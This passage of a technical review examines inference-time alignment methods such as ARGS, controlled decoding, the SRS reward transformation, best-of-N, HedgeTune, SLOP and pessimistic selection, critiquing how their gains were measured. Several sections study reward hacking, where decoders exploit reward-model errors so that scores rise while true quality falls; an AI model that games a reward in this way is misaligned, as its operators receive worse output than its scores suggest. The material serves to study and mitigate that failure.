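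An exact decoder does not accumulate divergence in this way. It multiplies each token's probability by W(s,v)/W(s), and W(s,v) becomes the denominator at the next step. When these factors are multiplied together, everything cancels except exp(r/β)/Z(x), so the total effect depends only on the final reward. The partial scores in ARGS do not cancel between steps, so ARGS can reward the same good opening sentence repeatedly through its effect on later candidates' scores.

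When predictions are exact, the total divergence of controlled decoding also has a limit that does not grow with length. The prediction for a partial response is then the average of the predictions one token later. By Jensen's inequality, each step multiplies a token's probability by at most exp(d/β), where d is the change in the prediction. These changes add up to the final reward minus the initial prediction, which is at most B, so the total divergence is at most B/β. Errors in a real network can break this averaging relation at every step, so TB/β remains the safe limit for a network of unknown accuracy.

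All of these limits assume that the decoder samples from the steered probabilities. Wang and colleagues decoded greedily in their experiments, so Proposition 1 does not apply to them. Greedy decoding always returns the same response, so its KL divergence from the base model is minus the log of that response's base probability. If the most probable token has probability 0.6 at each of 128 steps, unsteered greedy decoding is 65 nats from the base model, even though B is zero.

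If the reward is bounded, a greedy decoder still cannot choose a token more than exp(B/β) times less probable than the base model's most probable token. With an effective bound of 4 and a strength of 0.5, that factor is 7.4. An operator can also add up the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens, which the decoder has already computed, and compare the total with that of unsteered greedy decoding.

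### What each step costs

Almost all the time SRS takes in ARGS is spent on calls to the reward model, not on the transformation. Doubling the candidates from 10 to 20 raises the time per response from 29.8 to 55.7 seconds, and Wang and colleagues decided that the small gain in reward did not justify the extra time. These times are much longer than the 14 seconds they report for ARGS elsewhere in the paper, so the ratios are more useful than the absolute times.

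The added computation depends as much on the size of the reward model as on the number of calls to it. Rashid and colleagues (2024) estimate that scoring ten candidates per token adds 4.3 times the base model's computation when the language model is GPT2-large, but only 0.47 times when it is Llama-2-7B and the reward model is about a twentieth of its size. Best-of-10 adds nine times the base model's computation in both cases.

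When the two models are of similar size, scoring every candidate takes a lot of compute. Li and colleagues measured the following with LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF, where the unsteered model's average reward was 5.80.

| Method | Language model calls per response | Reward model calls per response | Minutes for 100 responses | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 235 | 7.65 |
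| ARGS with 40 candidates | 128 | 5,120 | 239 | 7.85 |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 76 | 8.30 |

FaRMA reduces computation by scoring every token in the vocabulary with a single call. On 100 Reddit summaries, it took 5 minutes, compared with 32 for ARGS, 29 for controlled decoding and 17 for CARDS. It also had the highest average reward of the four, at 2.05, followed by CARDS at 1.73.

A more recent comparison suggests that the benefit of token-level scoring depends heavily on the models. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) used Gemini-2.5-Pro to judge responses on HH-RLHF. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average score was 8.03 without steering, 8.12 with ARGS, 8.41 with CARDS and 8.67 with best-of-64. ARGS improved the score by about a seventh as much as best-of-64 and took slightly longer, at 212 minutes for 100 responses. With the smaller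 Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a weaker reward model, ARGS scored 8.09 and best-of-64 scored 8.11, while CARDS barely improved on the unsteered model. Lin and Zhang did not transform the reward for ARGS, and Wang and colleagues did not compare SRS with best-of-N, so it is unclear whether SRS would match best-of-64 on the larger model.

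## Setting the strength when the reward model is imperfect

An operator who tunes the reward strength using only the reward model's score can easily set it too high. In Wang, Lin and colleagues' ARGS experiment on Qwen3-8B, the score kept rising with the strength while GPT-4's approval fell below 40%. Capping each token's reward at 2 prevented this. GPT-4's ratings count ties in favour of steering, so steering would get at least 50% approval if the two decoders were equally good. With 300 judged prompts, the sampling error is about 3 percentage points, so the drop is too large to be chance.

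The cap and the strength both limit how much the reward can raise a token's log-probability. Without a cap, ARGS at strength 0.5 adds 4 to the log-probability of a token with a reward of 8. With a cap of 2, it adds at most 4 to any token's log-probability, even at strength 2. Neither setting led to hacking, but the reward model gave higher scores to text generated at high strength without a cap. An operator therefore needs a way to vary the strength and some evidence of quality from outside the reward model.

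### Mixing an aligned and an unaligned model

If someone has already trained a model on the reward, an operator can try other strengths without training it again. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, mix the trained model π₁ with the base model it started from:

π_w(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) × [π₁(y|x) / π_base(y|x)]^w.

If training reached the optimum for strength 1/β, then log(π₁/π_base) equals r/β plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Multiplying this logarithm by w therefore multiplies the strength by w. In the political example, a model trained at strength 1 gives the neutral response with probability 0.23. Setting w = 3 raises this to 0.69, the same probability that strength 3 would give.

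In practice, the decoder combines the two models' next-token logits (log-probabilities before normalisation), h₁ and h_base, as w × h₁ + (1 − w) × h_base, then normalises the result and samples from it. This needs no reward model, but running two language models doubles the time and memory.

Mixing token by token only approximates the exact tilt. In the earlier example, token A leads to a reward of 6 or −6 equally often and token B always leads to 4. A model trained at strength 1 favours A, and at w = 0.2 the mixture still multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.3, whereas the exact tilt at strength 0.2 would multiply them by 0.81.

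The approximation worked well on a Reddit summarisation task. Liu and colleagues trained a T5-Large model at strength 10, then tried w from 0.5 to 10, which corresponds to strengths from 5 to 100. They used a larger model, PaLM 2, to compare summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixtures performed much like models retrained at each strength, and both comparisons showed that the original strength was too low.

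High values of w made the text worse. Asked how to make a fake credit card, a Zephyr-7b mixture gave instructions at w = 0, a warning at w = 1 and partly incoherent text at w = 10. In another test, the reward depended only on whether a summary's length was between 40 and 50. As w rose, more summaries had the right length, but their quality fell. The operator can easily vary the strength with this method but still has to judge the results.

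### Finding where true quality peaks

HedgeTune, by Khalaf and colleagues, chooses the setting in four steps. It uses responses that have both a reward model score and a trusted score, which stands in for the true reward.

1. Draw responses from the base model and collect both scores.
2. Replace each reward model score with its percentile u among the base model's responses.
3. Estimate how the average true reward changes as the setting increases.
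4. Find the setting at which this rate of change is zero.

For best-of-N, let g(u) be the average true reward of responses at percentile u. The winner's percentile has density N·u^(N−1), so the average true reward is the integral of g(u)·N·u^(N−1) from 0 to 1. Differentiating with respect to N gives the condition for the peak:

∫ g(u) × (1 + N log u) × u^(N−1) du = 0.

Suppose the true reward equals the percentile for the bottom 95% of responses and is zero for the top 5%, which exploit an error in the reward model. The condition becomes N(N + 1) = 19.5, so N = 3.94, which rounds to 4.

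| N | Average percentile of the returned response | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

An operator who has already drawn 64 candidates can recover most of the loss with soft best-of-N. Selecting one with probability proportional to exp(4.5u) gives an average true reward of about 0.59, but best-of-4 does slightly better with a sixteenth of the computation.

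For soft best-of-N, the algorithm computes the covariance between percentile and true reward among the N candidates, weighted by their selection probabilities, and averages it over many sets of candidates. Increasing the strength helps as long as this average is positive. The published theorem instead uses the covariance over the decoder's whole output, which is correct only in the limit of large N. For example, the strength has no effect when there is a single candidate, but the covariance over the whole output is usually not zero.

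Khalaf and colleagues also claim that, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the curve has at most one turning point. This holds if g(u) rises and then falls, or falls and then rises, but not in general. Suppose the true reward is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles and in the top 0.1%, and 0 elsewhere. The average true reward under best-of-N is then 0.61 at N = 3, falls to 0.05 at N = 44 and climbs to 0.86 at N = 2,000. Even when there is only one turning point, it can be a minimum. Plotting the estimated curve over the full range of strengths the compute budget allows is therefore safer than relying on a root-finder.

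In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues drew 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the true reward fall as the score rose within a chosen top fraction of them. When that fraction was 5%, from about N = 50 onward, soft best-of-N at the tuned strength achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N.

A second experiment used AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, as the true reward. Much smaller reward models were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 of its comparisons, with 25% label noise in some runs. In runs with reward hacking, tuning N or the strength found the peak in true reward. In runs where the small model always disagreed with AlpacaRM, the best strength was zero. The experiment used about 10 million scored responses, which an operator could get from an automatic judge but not from people.

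### Tuning the weights on several scores

HedgeTune adjusts one number. SLOP (sharpened logarithmic opinion pool), by Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, adjusts a weight on the base model's log-probability and a weight on each of several other scores. Its target distribution is

π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)^ω₁ × exp(ω₂s₂(x,y) + … + ω_m s_m(x,y)).

Each s is a reward or another language model's log-probability. To approximate the target, the decoder draws N candidates from the base model and picks one with probability proportional to

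exp((ω₁ − 1) log π_base(y|x) + ω₂s₂(x,y) + … + ω_m s_m(x,y)).

The weight on the base model is ω₁ − 1 because the candidates already come from that model. Hard selection returns the candidate with the highest combined score instead of picking at random. When there is only one reward, with ω₁ = 1 and ω₂ ≥ 0, the method essentially reduces to HedgeTune for soft selection.

Calibration needs prompts whose responses someone can mark as right or wrong. It starts with all weights at 1 and repeatedly changes them in the direction that raises the average mark of the selected responses. The weight on a score should rise if that score has a positive covariance with the marks across the candidates, computed under the current selection probabilities. An optional penalty on large weights prevents them from growing without limit.

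Calibration can also make a weight negative. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino tested this on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by pairing the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B with an artificial reward that favoured the right answer at a chosen rate. They calibrated on 200 questions and tested on 4,041. When the reward was accurate, calibration relied almost entirely on it. As the reward got worse, calibration reduced its weight, and accuracy fell back to about the 63.4% achieved by sampling from the model alone. When the reward was right less than 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, calibration gave it a negative weight, so a high reward counted as evidence against an answer.

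The main test used GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Four small language models each scored every candidate by its average log-probability per token, and each served in turn as the base model. The calibration set had 200 problems and the test set had 1,119. The table averages accuracy over values of N from 20 to 200.

| Base model | One sample | Strongest best-of-N | SLOP, random selection | SLOP, hard selection |
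| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

Most of the gain comes from selection, which best-of-N already provides. Calibration with hard selection adds 2.8 points to the strongest best-of-N for Qwen2-1.5B but nothing for Phi-3.5, the strongest of the four models. This is because, with Qwen2 as the base model, Phi-3.5 gets a weight of 35.0 and no other model gets more than 2, so the decoder mostly uses Phi-3.5 to choose among Qwen2's answers. A single sample from Phi-3.5 is right 81.5% of the time, so an operator who can run Phi-3.5 would do better to generate answers with it.

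Adding scores helps most if their errors are independent. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino derive a formula for choosing between a right and a wrong answer when the scores' margins in favour of the right one are normally distributed. If each margin averages 1 with a standard deviation of 2, one score is right 69% of the time. Adding four independent scores raises this to 84%, but adding four scores with a correlation of 0.5 raises it only to 74%, and adding more of these correlated scores cannot raise it above 76%. Several reward models trained on the same comparisons may therefore add little.

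### What reward error and coverage allow

Tuning finds the best available setting, but the reward model and the base model limit how good that setting can be. Huang and colleagues measure the reward model's quality by ε, its root-mean-square error over the base model's responses to a prompt. They measure the base model's quality by its coverage of a better distribution π* that the decoder tries to match. The coverage number C is the average of π*(y|x)/π_base(y|x) over responses drawn from π*, and a larger C means worse coverage. For example, if 1% of the base model's responses are good and π* is the base model restricted to those responses, then C = 100.

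Any steered distribution π also has a coverage number, C_π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average absolute error over the steered responses is at most √C_π × ε. For the tilted distribution, C_π equals 1 + V, where V is the quantity in the soft best-of-N guarantee. A range cap with k = 4 therefore keeps the average error below 1.25ε, while k = 25,000 raises the limit to 79ε. One way to choose the reward bound B is to estimate ε from trusted scores for a sample of base-model responses, decide how much error is acceptable, and solve for k.

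For best-of-N, the corresponding limit is √N × ε, because best-of-N increases a response's probability by at most a factor of N. Suppose the base model gives a worthless response once in 10,000 draws, and the reward model scores it at 1 instead of 0 but scores every other response correctly and below 1. Then ε is only 0.01. Best-of-100 returns the worthless response 1% of the time, but best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time.

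Up to a constant factor, Huang and colleagues prove that the average true reward of best-of-N falls short of that of π* by at most

R × C × log(R/ε) / N + √N × ε,

where R is the largest possible reward and N is at least a constant times C log(R/ε). The first term shrinks as N grows, because the candidates are more likely to include a good response. The second grows, because they are also more likely to include an overrated one. At the best N, the bound is proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, and they construct cases where best-of-N can do no better.

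Under any selection rule, reward error causes a shortfall of at least ¼√C × ε for some combination of rewards and base model. With C = 100 and ε = 0.02, this limit is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap between the limit and the best-of-N bound matters most for accurate reward models, because making ε 1,000 times smaller makes the limit 1,000 times smaller but the best-of-N bound only 100 times smaller.

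Best-of-N comes much closer to the limit if π* does not raise any single response's probability too much. When π* is the base model restricted to good responses, every good response's probability rises by the same factor C, and a well-chosen N matches the limit up to constant and logarithmic factors. Choosing N is difficult because the right value varies between prompts and depends on the unknown error.

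### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues propose a rule, InferenceTimePessimism, that gives high scores less influence than the exponential tilt does. It multiplies each response's base probability by

w(x,y) = max(0, (r(x,y) − a(x)) / ρ).

The parameter ρ sets how cautious the decoder is, and the cut-off a(x) makes the average weight over the base model's responses equal to 1. This distribution maximises the average reward minus ρ times the χ² divergence, which equals (C_π − 1)/2. The penalty therefore increases with C_π, the coverage number in the error bound above, which limits how far the decoder shifts towards responses whose scores there is little reason to trust.

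The algorithm has four steps.

1. Draw N responses from the base model and score them.
2. Sort the scores and find the cut-off a at which the average weight is 1.
3. Draw up to N new responses and accept each with probability w divided by the largest weight any response could have.
4. Return the first accepted response, or one more draw from the base model if none is accepted.

For the ten scores from 1 to 5.5 used earlier, ρ = 1 gives a cut-off of 1.94. The responses scoring 1 and 1.5 get zero weight, the one scoring 4 gets 2.06, and the best gets 3.56. The best response is therefore returned 36% of the time. If 5.5 is the highest possible score, accepting a response takes 3.6 draws on average.

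The weight gives the same distribution as tilting at strength 1 by the transformed reward log((r − a)/ρ), which falls steeply near the cut-off and flattens at high scores. In the earlier example, the base model gives a garbled response once in a million draws, and the reward model scores it at 1,000 when other scores are near 0. With ρ = 1, pessimistic selection in the limit of many draws returns this response about one time in a thousand, while the exponential tilt at strength 1 would return it almost every time.

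Up to a constant factor, the shortfall in true reward is at most

√C × ε + ρ × C + ε²/ρ,

provided that N exceeds roughly R/ρ times a logarithm. The second term is the cost of too much caution and the third the cost of too little. Setting ρ = ε/√C makes all three terms equal to √C × ε, which matches the limit for any rule. N no longer appears in the bound, so a fixed ρ protects against unlimited decline as N grows. Performance can still fall with N if it starts out above the guaranteed level.

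On GSM8K with the OASST reward model, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, for several base models. Pessimistic selection did not decline in this way. But the best ρ depends on C and ε, which the operator doesn't know, and Huang and colleagues found that tuning ρ matters for good results. The advantage of pessimistic selection over best-of-N is that the operator can tune ρ for quality and separately set N by the available computation.

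### Whether finite data can be enough

These guarantees take the reward model's error as given. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) ask in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* when a finite amount of labelled data is enough to learn to select good responses. In their setting, every response is either good or bad, and the base model gives a good one with probability at least γ on essentially every prompt. The learner sees prompts with several labelled responses each, and knows a class of reward functions that includes the true one. It must then pick a good response from N candidates for a new prompt.

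Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning is possible if and only if the class of reward functions has a finite alignment dimension. The definition uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. If the class has a reward function for every possible way of making one response good and the other bad in each of d pairs, data on some of those pairs gives no information about the rest. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which such a set of pairs exists.

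Their procedure trains a comparator on pairs with one good and one bad response. For a new prompt, it compares every pair of candidates and returns the one with the most wins. If the comparator is right on all mixed pairs, the winner must be good, because with b bad candidates, every good one wins at least b comparisons, while a bad one can beat only the other b − 1 bad ones.

To fail at most a fraction η of the time, it is enough to have N ≥ (1/γ) log(2/η) candidates and about N²/η × (d + log(1/δ)) training prompts, where δ is the chance that training fails. The second formula ignores constants and other logarithmic factors, so it shows how the requirement grows but doesn't give a usable estimate. For γ = 0.1 and η = 0.05, N is 37, and each new prompt takes 666 comparisons. With d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the second formula gives about 360,000 training prompts.

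Learning a good-or-bad reward and then using it to select a response can fail even when a good response is easy to select. Suppose a response is good if its length is within a limit that varies unpredictably between prompts, and the base model gives one response just within the limit and one just above it. No function fixed in advance can reliably classify responses to new prompts, but choosing the shorter response always works if the candidates include a good one. A real-valued reward that falls with length would also work here, so the example is not evidence against ordinary reward models. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether learning a real-valued reward is enough in general, as well as the case of training on pairwise preferences, which is how most reward models learn.

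### Labels and prompts for calibration

Calibrating SLOP on 200 problems can require marking up to 40,000 answers, because each problem can have up to 200 candidates. On GSM8K, a program can mark them by comparing the final number with the known solution. For helpfulness or tone, a person or a judge model has to mark every answer. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language model as the judge, or a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every request. HedgeTune then finds the best setting according to that judge, so any errors the judge shares with the reward model affect the setting.

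The marks also have to cover the responses that strong steering selects. On 96% of prompts, best-of-64 returns a response that the reward model scores in the top 5%, but a random sample of 200 base-model responses contains only about ten such responses. An operator with a limited budget should therefore mark a larger share of the high-scoring responses and correct for the uneven sampling when computing averages.

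Calibration prompts need to resemble users' prompts, as they do when tuning a safety multiplier. If the reward model in the earlier HedgeTune example overrates only the top 1% of responses to the calibration prompts, the best N is 9 or 10. If users' prompts are harder to score and the model overrates the top 20% of responses to them, the best N is 2. Best-of-9 would then give an average true reward of 0.10 on users' prompts, compared with 0.32 without steering. Calibrating separately for each main type of request reduces this risk, but leaves fewer labels for tuning each setting.

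A calibrated setting is specific to one combination of base model, reward model, transformation and decoder. Changing the sharpness α of the SRS sigmoid, for example, changes the gaps between rewards, so the old strength may no longer be right. An operator without trusted labels cannot locate the peak for any combination. In that case, a low strength and a tight range cap are safer because they limit how far steering can amplify the reward model's errors.

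## Testing whether the gain is real

The usual evidence that a reward transformation works is a higher average score from a reward model, but that score can rise while quality falls. The main evaluation of SRS is a useful example because Wang and colleagues added a GPT-4 judge and several robustness tests. Their abstract accurately reports a consistently higher average reward and win-or-tie rates above 66% against every baseline, averaged over settings, but these results are weaker evidence than they appear.

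### The main comparison

Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct answered the same 1,000 test prompts from HH-RLHF and SHP with each method, using greedy decoding. A public reward model from the Skywork series guided each language model and also scored the answers.

Wang and colleagues tuned in two stages on separate validation prompts. They first varied the reward strength for the original reward and kept the best value before hacking or oversteering began, which was 0.5 for ARGS and 1.5 for controlled decoding. They then used that strength for every method and searched over five values of B and three of α for SRS, and five values of B for min-max scaling. Standardising has no setting to tune.

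| Setting | Unsteered | Original reward | Min-max | Standardised | SRS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen, ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.02 | 3.33 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen, controlled decoding | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.17 | 3.00 | 3.23 |
| SHP, Qwen, ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.40 |
| SHP, Qwen, controlled decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.09 | 2.65 | 3.37 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama, ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 0.37 | 2.04 |
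| SHP, Llama, ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.20 | 2.83 | 3.29 |
| Gemma-2-27B, ARGS (600 prompts) | −7.74 | −6.80 | −6.48 | −7.36 | −6.31 |

Controlled decoding on Llama is missing because it failed even with the original reward. The Gemma run, added later with its own Skywork reward model, suggests that the gain is not confined to 8B models.

SRS comes first in all seven rows. If it were no better than the original reward and the rows were independent, it would win all seven less than 1% of the time. However, the rows share prompts and models, so they are not independent. The gains are modest, ranging from 0.10 to 0.49. On the Bradley–Terry scale, people would prefer the SRS response 52.5% of the time at a gap of 0.10 and 62% of the time at 0.49. In most rows, steering with the original reward raises the score much more than transforming that reward does. On HH-RLHF with Llama, for example, the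 original reward adds 2.11 to the unsteered score and SRS adds another 0.17.

The results have no standard errors. With 1,000 prompts, a gain of 0.10 exceeds the 95% margin of error only if the per-prompt difference between the two methods has a standard deviation below about 1.6. Controlled decoding also varies between training runs, because each transformation needs its own trained network and two runs on the same data would produce different networks.

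Wang and colleagues also measured diversity by how often phrases were repeated, and coherence by how similar the embeddings of the prompt and response were. SRS scored within 0.01 of the original reward on both measures in all six main settings. This rules out the crudest kind of degeneration, but a fluent, relevant answer would pass both checks even if it were wrong.

### The GPT-4 comparison

For each setting and baseline, GPT-4 scored both responses from 1 to 10 on 300 prompts, with the order randomised. The table gives the share of prompts on which the SRS response scored at least as high as the baseline's.

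| Setting | Against original reward | Against min-max | Against standardised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen, ARGS | 66.7% | 64.3% | 63.0% |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen, controlled decoding | 69.0% | 76.0% | 69.0% |
| SHP, Qwen, ARGS | 75.3% | 75.0% | 72.3% |
| SHP, Qwen, controlled decoding | 64.0% | 76.0% | 69.0% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama, ARGS | 59.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| SHP, Llama, ARGS | 66.7% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
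| Average | 66.8% | 69.6% | 66.7% |

Ties count as successes here, so the right benchmark is (1 + t)/2 rather than 50%, where t is the share of comparisons that are ties. Two equally good methods would each win (1 − t)/2 of the time and tie t of the time. Whole-number scores from 1 to 10 make ties likely, and two greedy decoders that share a base model may sometimes produce the same text. Wang and colleagues do not report the share of ties.

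Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models...*, used GPT-4 to compare their decoder with best-of-N in twelve settings on the same two datasets, and reported wins, draws and losses separately. Draws made up between 5.7% and 50% of comparisons, averaging about 20%. In one setting, their decoder won 25%, drew 50% and lost 25%, so both methods had a win-or-tie rate of 75%.

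SRS lost 33.2% of comparisons against the original reward on average, but the tie counts are missing. If 20% were ties, SRS would have won 46.8%, or about 59% of the comparisons that had a winner, which would be a real lead. If 34% were ties, it would have no lead. On HH-RLHF with Llama, SRS lost 40.7%, so even 20% ties would put it slightly behind. My best guess is that SRS has a moderate average advantage that may be absent in some settings, but we would need the tie counts to be sure.

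Sampling error is a smaller problem. With 300 prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points for one of these percentages and roughly 2 points for an average over six settings.

Across all 18 comparisons, larger gains in reward-model score also did not go with higher GPT-4 rates. On HH-RLHF with Llama, SRS beats the original reward by 0.17 and standardising by 1.67, yet the GPT-4 rate is 59.3% in both cases. A gap of 1.67 on every prompt would imply a preference of about 84%. This may be partly because GPT-4 gave one overall score for helpfulness, harmlessness, accuracy, creativity and other qualities. Chittepu and colleagues found that a smaller GPT model barely separated helpfulness from harmlessness even when it rated them individually.

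In four of the six published examples, the user asks for something harmful and SRS refuses, while the original reward produces at least a partial answer. In a fifth, a nervous student asks for advice on a first conference talk. The response steered by the original reward starts planning aloud how to help "this user", while the SRS response answers directly. Six chosen examples prove little, but they suggest that an overall score can hide these differences. Refusals and visible planning are worth counting separately, because an operator might get both improvements from a system prompt.

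This test did not use GPT-4 to compare SRS with the unsteered model, so the rates can help someone choose among steering methods but not decide whether to steer at all.

### A different scorer, and noise

In the main table, the reward model that guides decoding also scores the result, so any error in that model that the decoder exploits counts as a gain. To address this, Wang and colleagues guided decoding with one reward model and scored the results with another, using HH-RLHF prompts.

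| Language model and decoder | Guide | Scorer | Original reward | Min-max | Standardised | SRS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, ARGS | Skywork-Llama | Skywork-Qwen | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.09 | 3.40 |
| Qwen, controlled decoding | UltraRM-13B | Skywork-Llama | −0.97 | −1.07 | −0.86 | −0.66 |
| Qwen, ARGS | Skywork-Qwen | UltraRM-13B | −4.58 | −4.60 | −4.60 | −4.52 |

SRS ranks first again, which is the paper's best evidence that its gain doesn't come only from exploiting one reward model's errors. The largest open question is how the unsteered model would score. Without that figure, all four methods could be worse than no steering. The first row is also a weaker test than the others, because both reward models come from the Skywork series and may share errors.

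The last row shows a gain of only 0.06, which Wang and colleagues attribute to disagreement between the two reward models. They had three reward models rank ten responses to each of 300 prompts. UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen disagreed on 40.3% of pairs and ranked the same response first for 19.7% of prompts, where random rankings would give 50% and 10%. UltraRM and Skywork-Llama disagreed on 31.0% of pairs and ranked the same response first for 35.7% of prompts. The explanation is plausible, but if two respected reward models agree only somewhat more often than chance, a gain on either one is weak evidence about what users want.

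In another test, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the guiding reward and scored the responses with the noise-free reward. With ARGS and Qwen, the score for SRS fell from 3.33 to 3.31 on HH-RLHF and stayed at 3.40 on SHP. The score for the original reward fell from 3.23 to 3.14 on HH-RLHF but rose from 3.26 to 3.31 on SHP. Noise is unlikely to improve a reward, so this rise suggests differences of about 0.05 can arise by chance. Several of the gaps between SRS and min-max scaling are not much larger.

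Random noise is also the easy case, because a decoder cannot exploit noise that is independent of the text. Reward hacking comes from recurring errors, such as consistently overrating lists, which a decoder can exploit at every step.

SRS also kept its lead in the earlier test, where a network trained on SHP was used on other prompts, so the gain does not depend on training and testing with the same kind of prompt.

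### How much of the gain is tuning

SRS was tuned over 15 combinations of B and α, while the original reward had nothing left to tune once its strength was fixed. The tuning used validation prompts, so it does not inflate the test scores directly, but it gives SRS more chances to fit each combination of model, dataset and decoder. However, every method used the strength that worked best for the original reward, and SRS might have done better at another.

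Wang and colleagues tested whether the settings transfer by running ARGS with those tuned for controlled decoding. On SHP, the reward was 3.40, well above the best baseline's 3.26. But the two decoders have the same tuned settings on SHP, B = 10 and α = 2, so this run repeated the main experiment. Only the HH-RLHF run tested transfer, and there SRS lost nearly all of its gain, scoring 3.24 against 3.23 for the original reward.

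They also changed the tuned settings slightly. On HH-RLHF with Llama, SRS scored 1.94 and 2.04 under two altered settings, compared with 2.04 when tuned and 1.87 for the original reward. On SHP with controlled decoding, SRS stayed ahead whether α was raised or lowered. Across these four results and the one real transfer, SRS kept on average a little under half of its tuned gain. SRS thus still improves on the original reward when tuning is imperfect, but an operator who copies the published settings should expect a smaller gain.

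### Equal strength is not equal divergence

None of the robustness tests deals with KL divergence. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* describes each value of β as one point on a trade-off between reward and divergence, and treats measuring the two as separate tasks. Wang and colleagues measured the reward at one point per method and did not report the divergence.

On HH-RLHF with Qwen and ARGS, raising the strength of the original reward beyond 0.5 also increased the average reward, but it lowered GPT-4 ratings. The 0.10 increase from SRS could therefore come from choosing better tokens or just from steering more strongly.

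The earlier example with three candidate tokens shows why these are hard to tell apart. At strength 0.5, only SRS chooses the second token, but the original reward makes the same choice at strength 0.6, with the same gain in reward and the same loss of log-probability. SRS therefore appears responsible for the whole gain if we compare the two at equal strength, but has no advantage at equal divergence.

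Over a full response the two methods might well differ, since SRS also holds back improbable tokens with very high scores. One could test this by running the original reward at several strengths, plotting the reward obtained against the fall in the response's base log-probability, and checking whether SRS lies above the curve. This requires little beyond the extra runs.

### Tests by other groups

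No independent test of SRS appears to have been published by early December 2026. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) cites the method among related work on Stackelberg games but does not replicate it.

Other groups have tested the decoders that SRS builds on, and ARGS did poorly. Kanai and colleagues compared it with best-of-1,024 on HH-RLHF and SHP, using three language models and two reward models, and ARGS had the lower average reward in all twelve combinations. The closest result was −3.94 for ARGS against −2.38 for best-of-1,024, with Llama-3-8B on SHP. The comparison is uneven because generating 1,024 responses takes far more computation than most operators would accept, but it does show that plain ARGS is a weak baseline. Wang and colleagues did not include best-of-N at any N.

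Results for controlled decoding depend on who implements it. Chittepu and colleagues had to write their own version because there was no public code, and it was the strongest token-level method they tried on a small Llama model. Wang and colleagues rewrote much of an existing version, which failed on a larger Llama model. A replication of SRS would need the trained prediction networks as well as the formula.

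### Measurements that would settle it

A reader could trust a claim like this one if it came with the following.

- **Wins, ties and losses as separate numbers**, against the unsteered model as well as the other methods. About 1,500 prompts would bring the margin down to 2.5 points.
- **Scores from a reward model that took no part in decoding or tuning**, including the unsteered model's score. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) uses this design, with one reward model to pick responses and a stronger one to evaluate them.
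- **Reward and judged quality at several strengths for every method**, plotted against KL divergence or, for greedy decoding, against the fall in base log-probability.
- **The same tuning budget for every method**, with the strength retuned each time.
- **The standard error of the difference between methods**, and repeated training runs wherever a method trains a network.
- **Best-of-N at the same computing time.**
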